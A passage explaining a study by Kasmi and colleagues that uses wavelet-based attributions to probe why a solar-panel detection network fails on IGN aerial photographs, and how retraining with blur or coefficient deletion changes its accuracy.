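The solar-panel study used an earlier version that masks random groups of wavelet coefficients, converts the result back into an image and runs the network on it. It repeats this many times to estimate how much of the variation in the output involves each group. In one photograph, the network's prediction depended on the panel at three scales, and on a nearby swimming pool only at the scale of 4 to 8 pixels. In another example, the network relied on the panel's grid pattern at that same scale in the Google photograph. The IGN photograph lacked the pattern, and the network no longer recognised the panel.

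These examples suggest why the network failed, but the overall measurements are less convincing. Across 4,321 test photographs, Kasmi and colleagues compared each Google image with its IGN counterpart at scales above 8 pixels. The network's prediction tended to change more when the two images were less similar, with a correlation of −0.41 between similarity and change. That result uses only the photographs, not the attributions. The change in the attributions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the change in the prediction, with a p-value of 0.19, so the relation could easily be due to chance.

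Kasmi and colleagues then trained new networks on blurred Google photographs, to discourage them from relying on fine detail. These networks found 98% of the panels in IGN photographs, up from 30%, but correctly rejected only 49% of the photographs without panels, down from 96%. When the training also involved randomly deleting a fifth of the wavelet coefficients at chosen scales, the networks found 47% of the panels and correctly rejected 87% of the photographs without them. A network trained on IGN photographs found 96% and correctly rejected 82%. Fine detail seems to have been part of the problem, although Kasmi and colleagues chose the amount of blur by comparing the two providers' photographs by eye, which gave the new networks some help with the IGN images.
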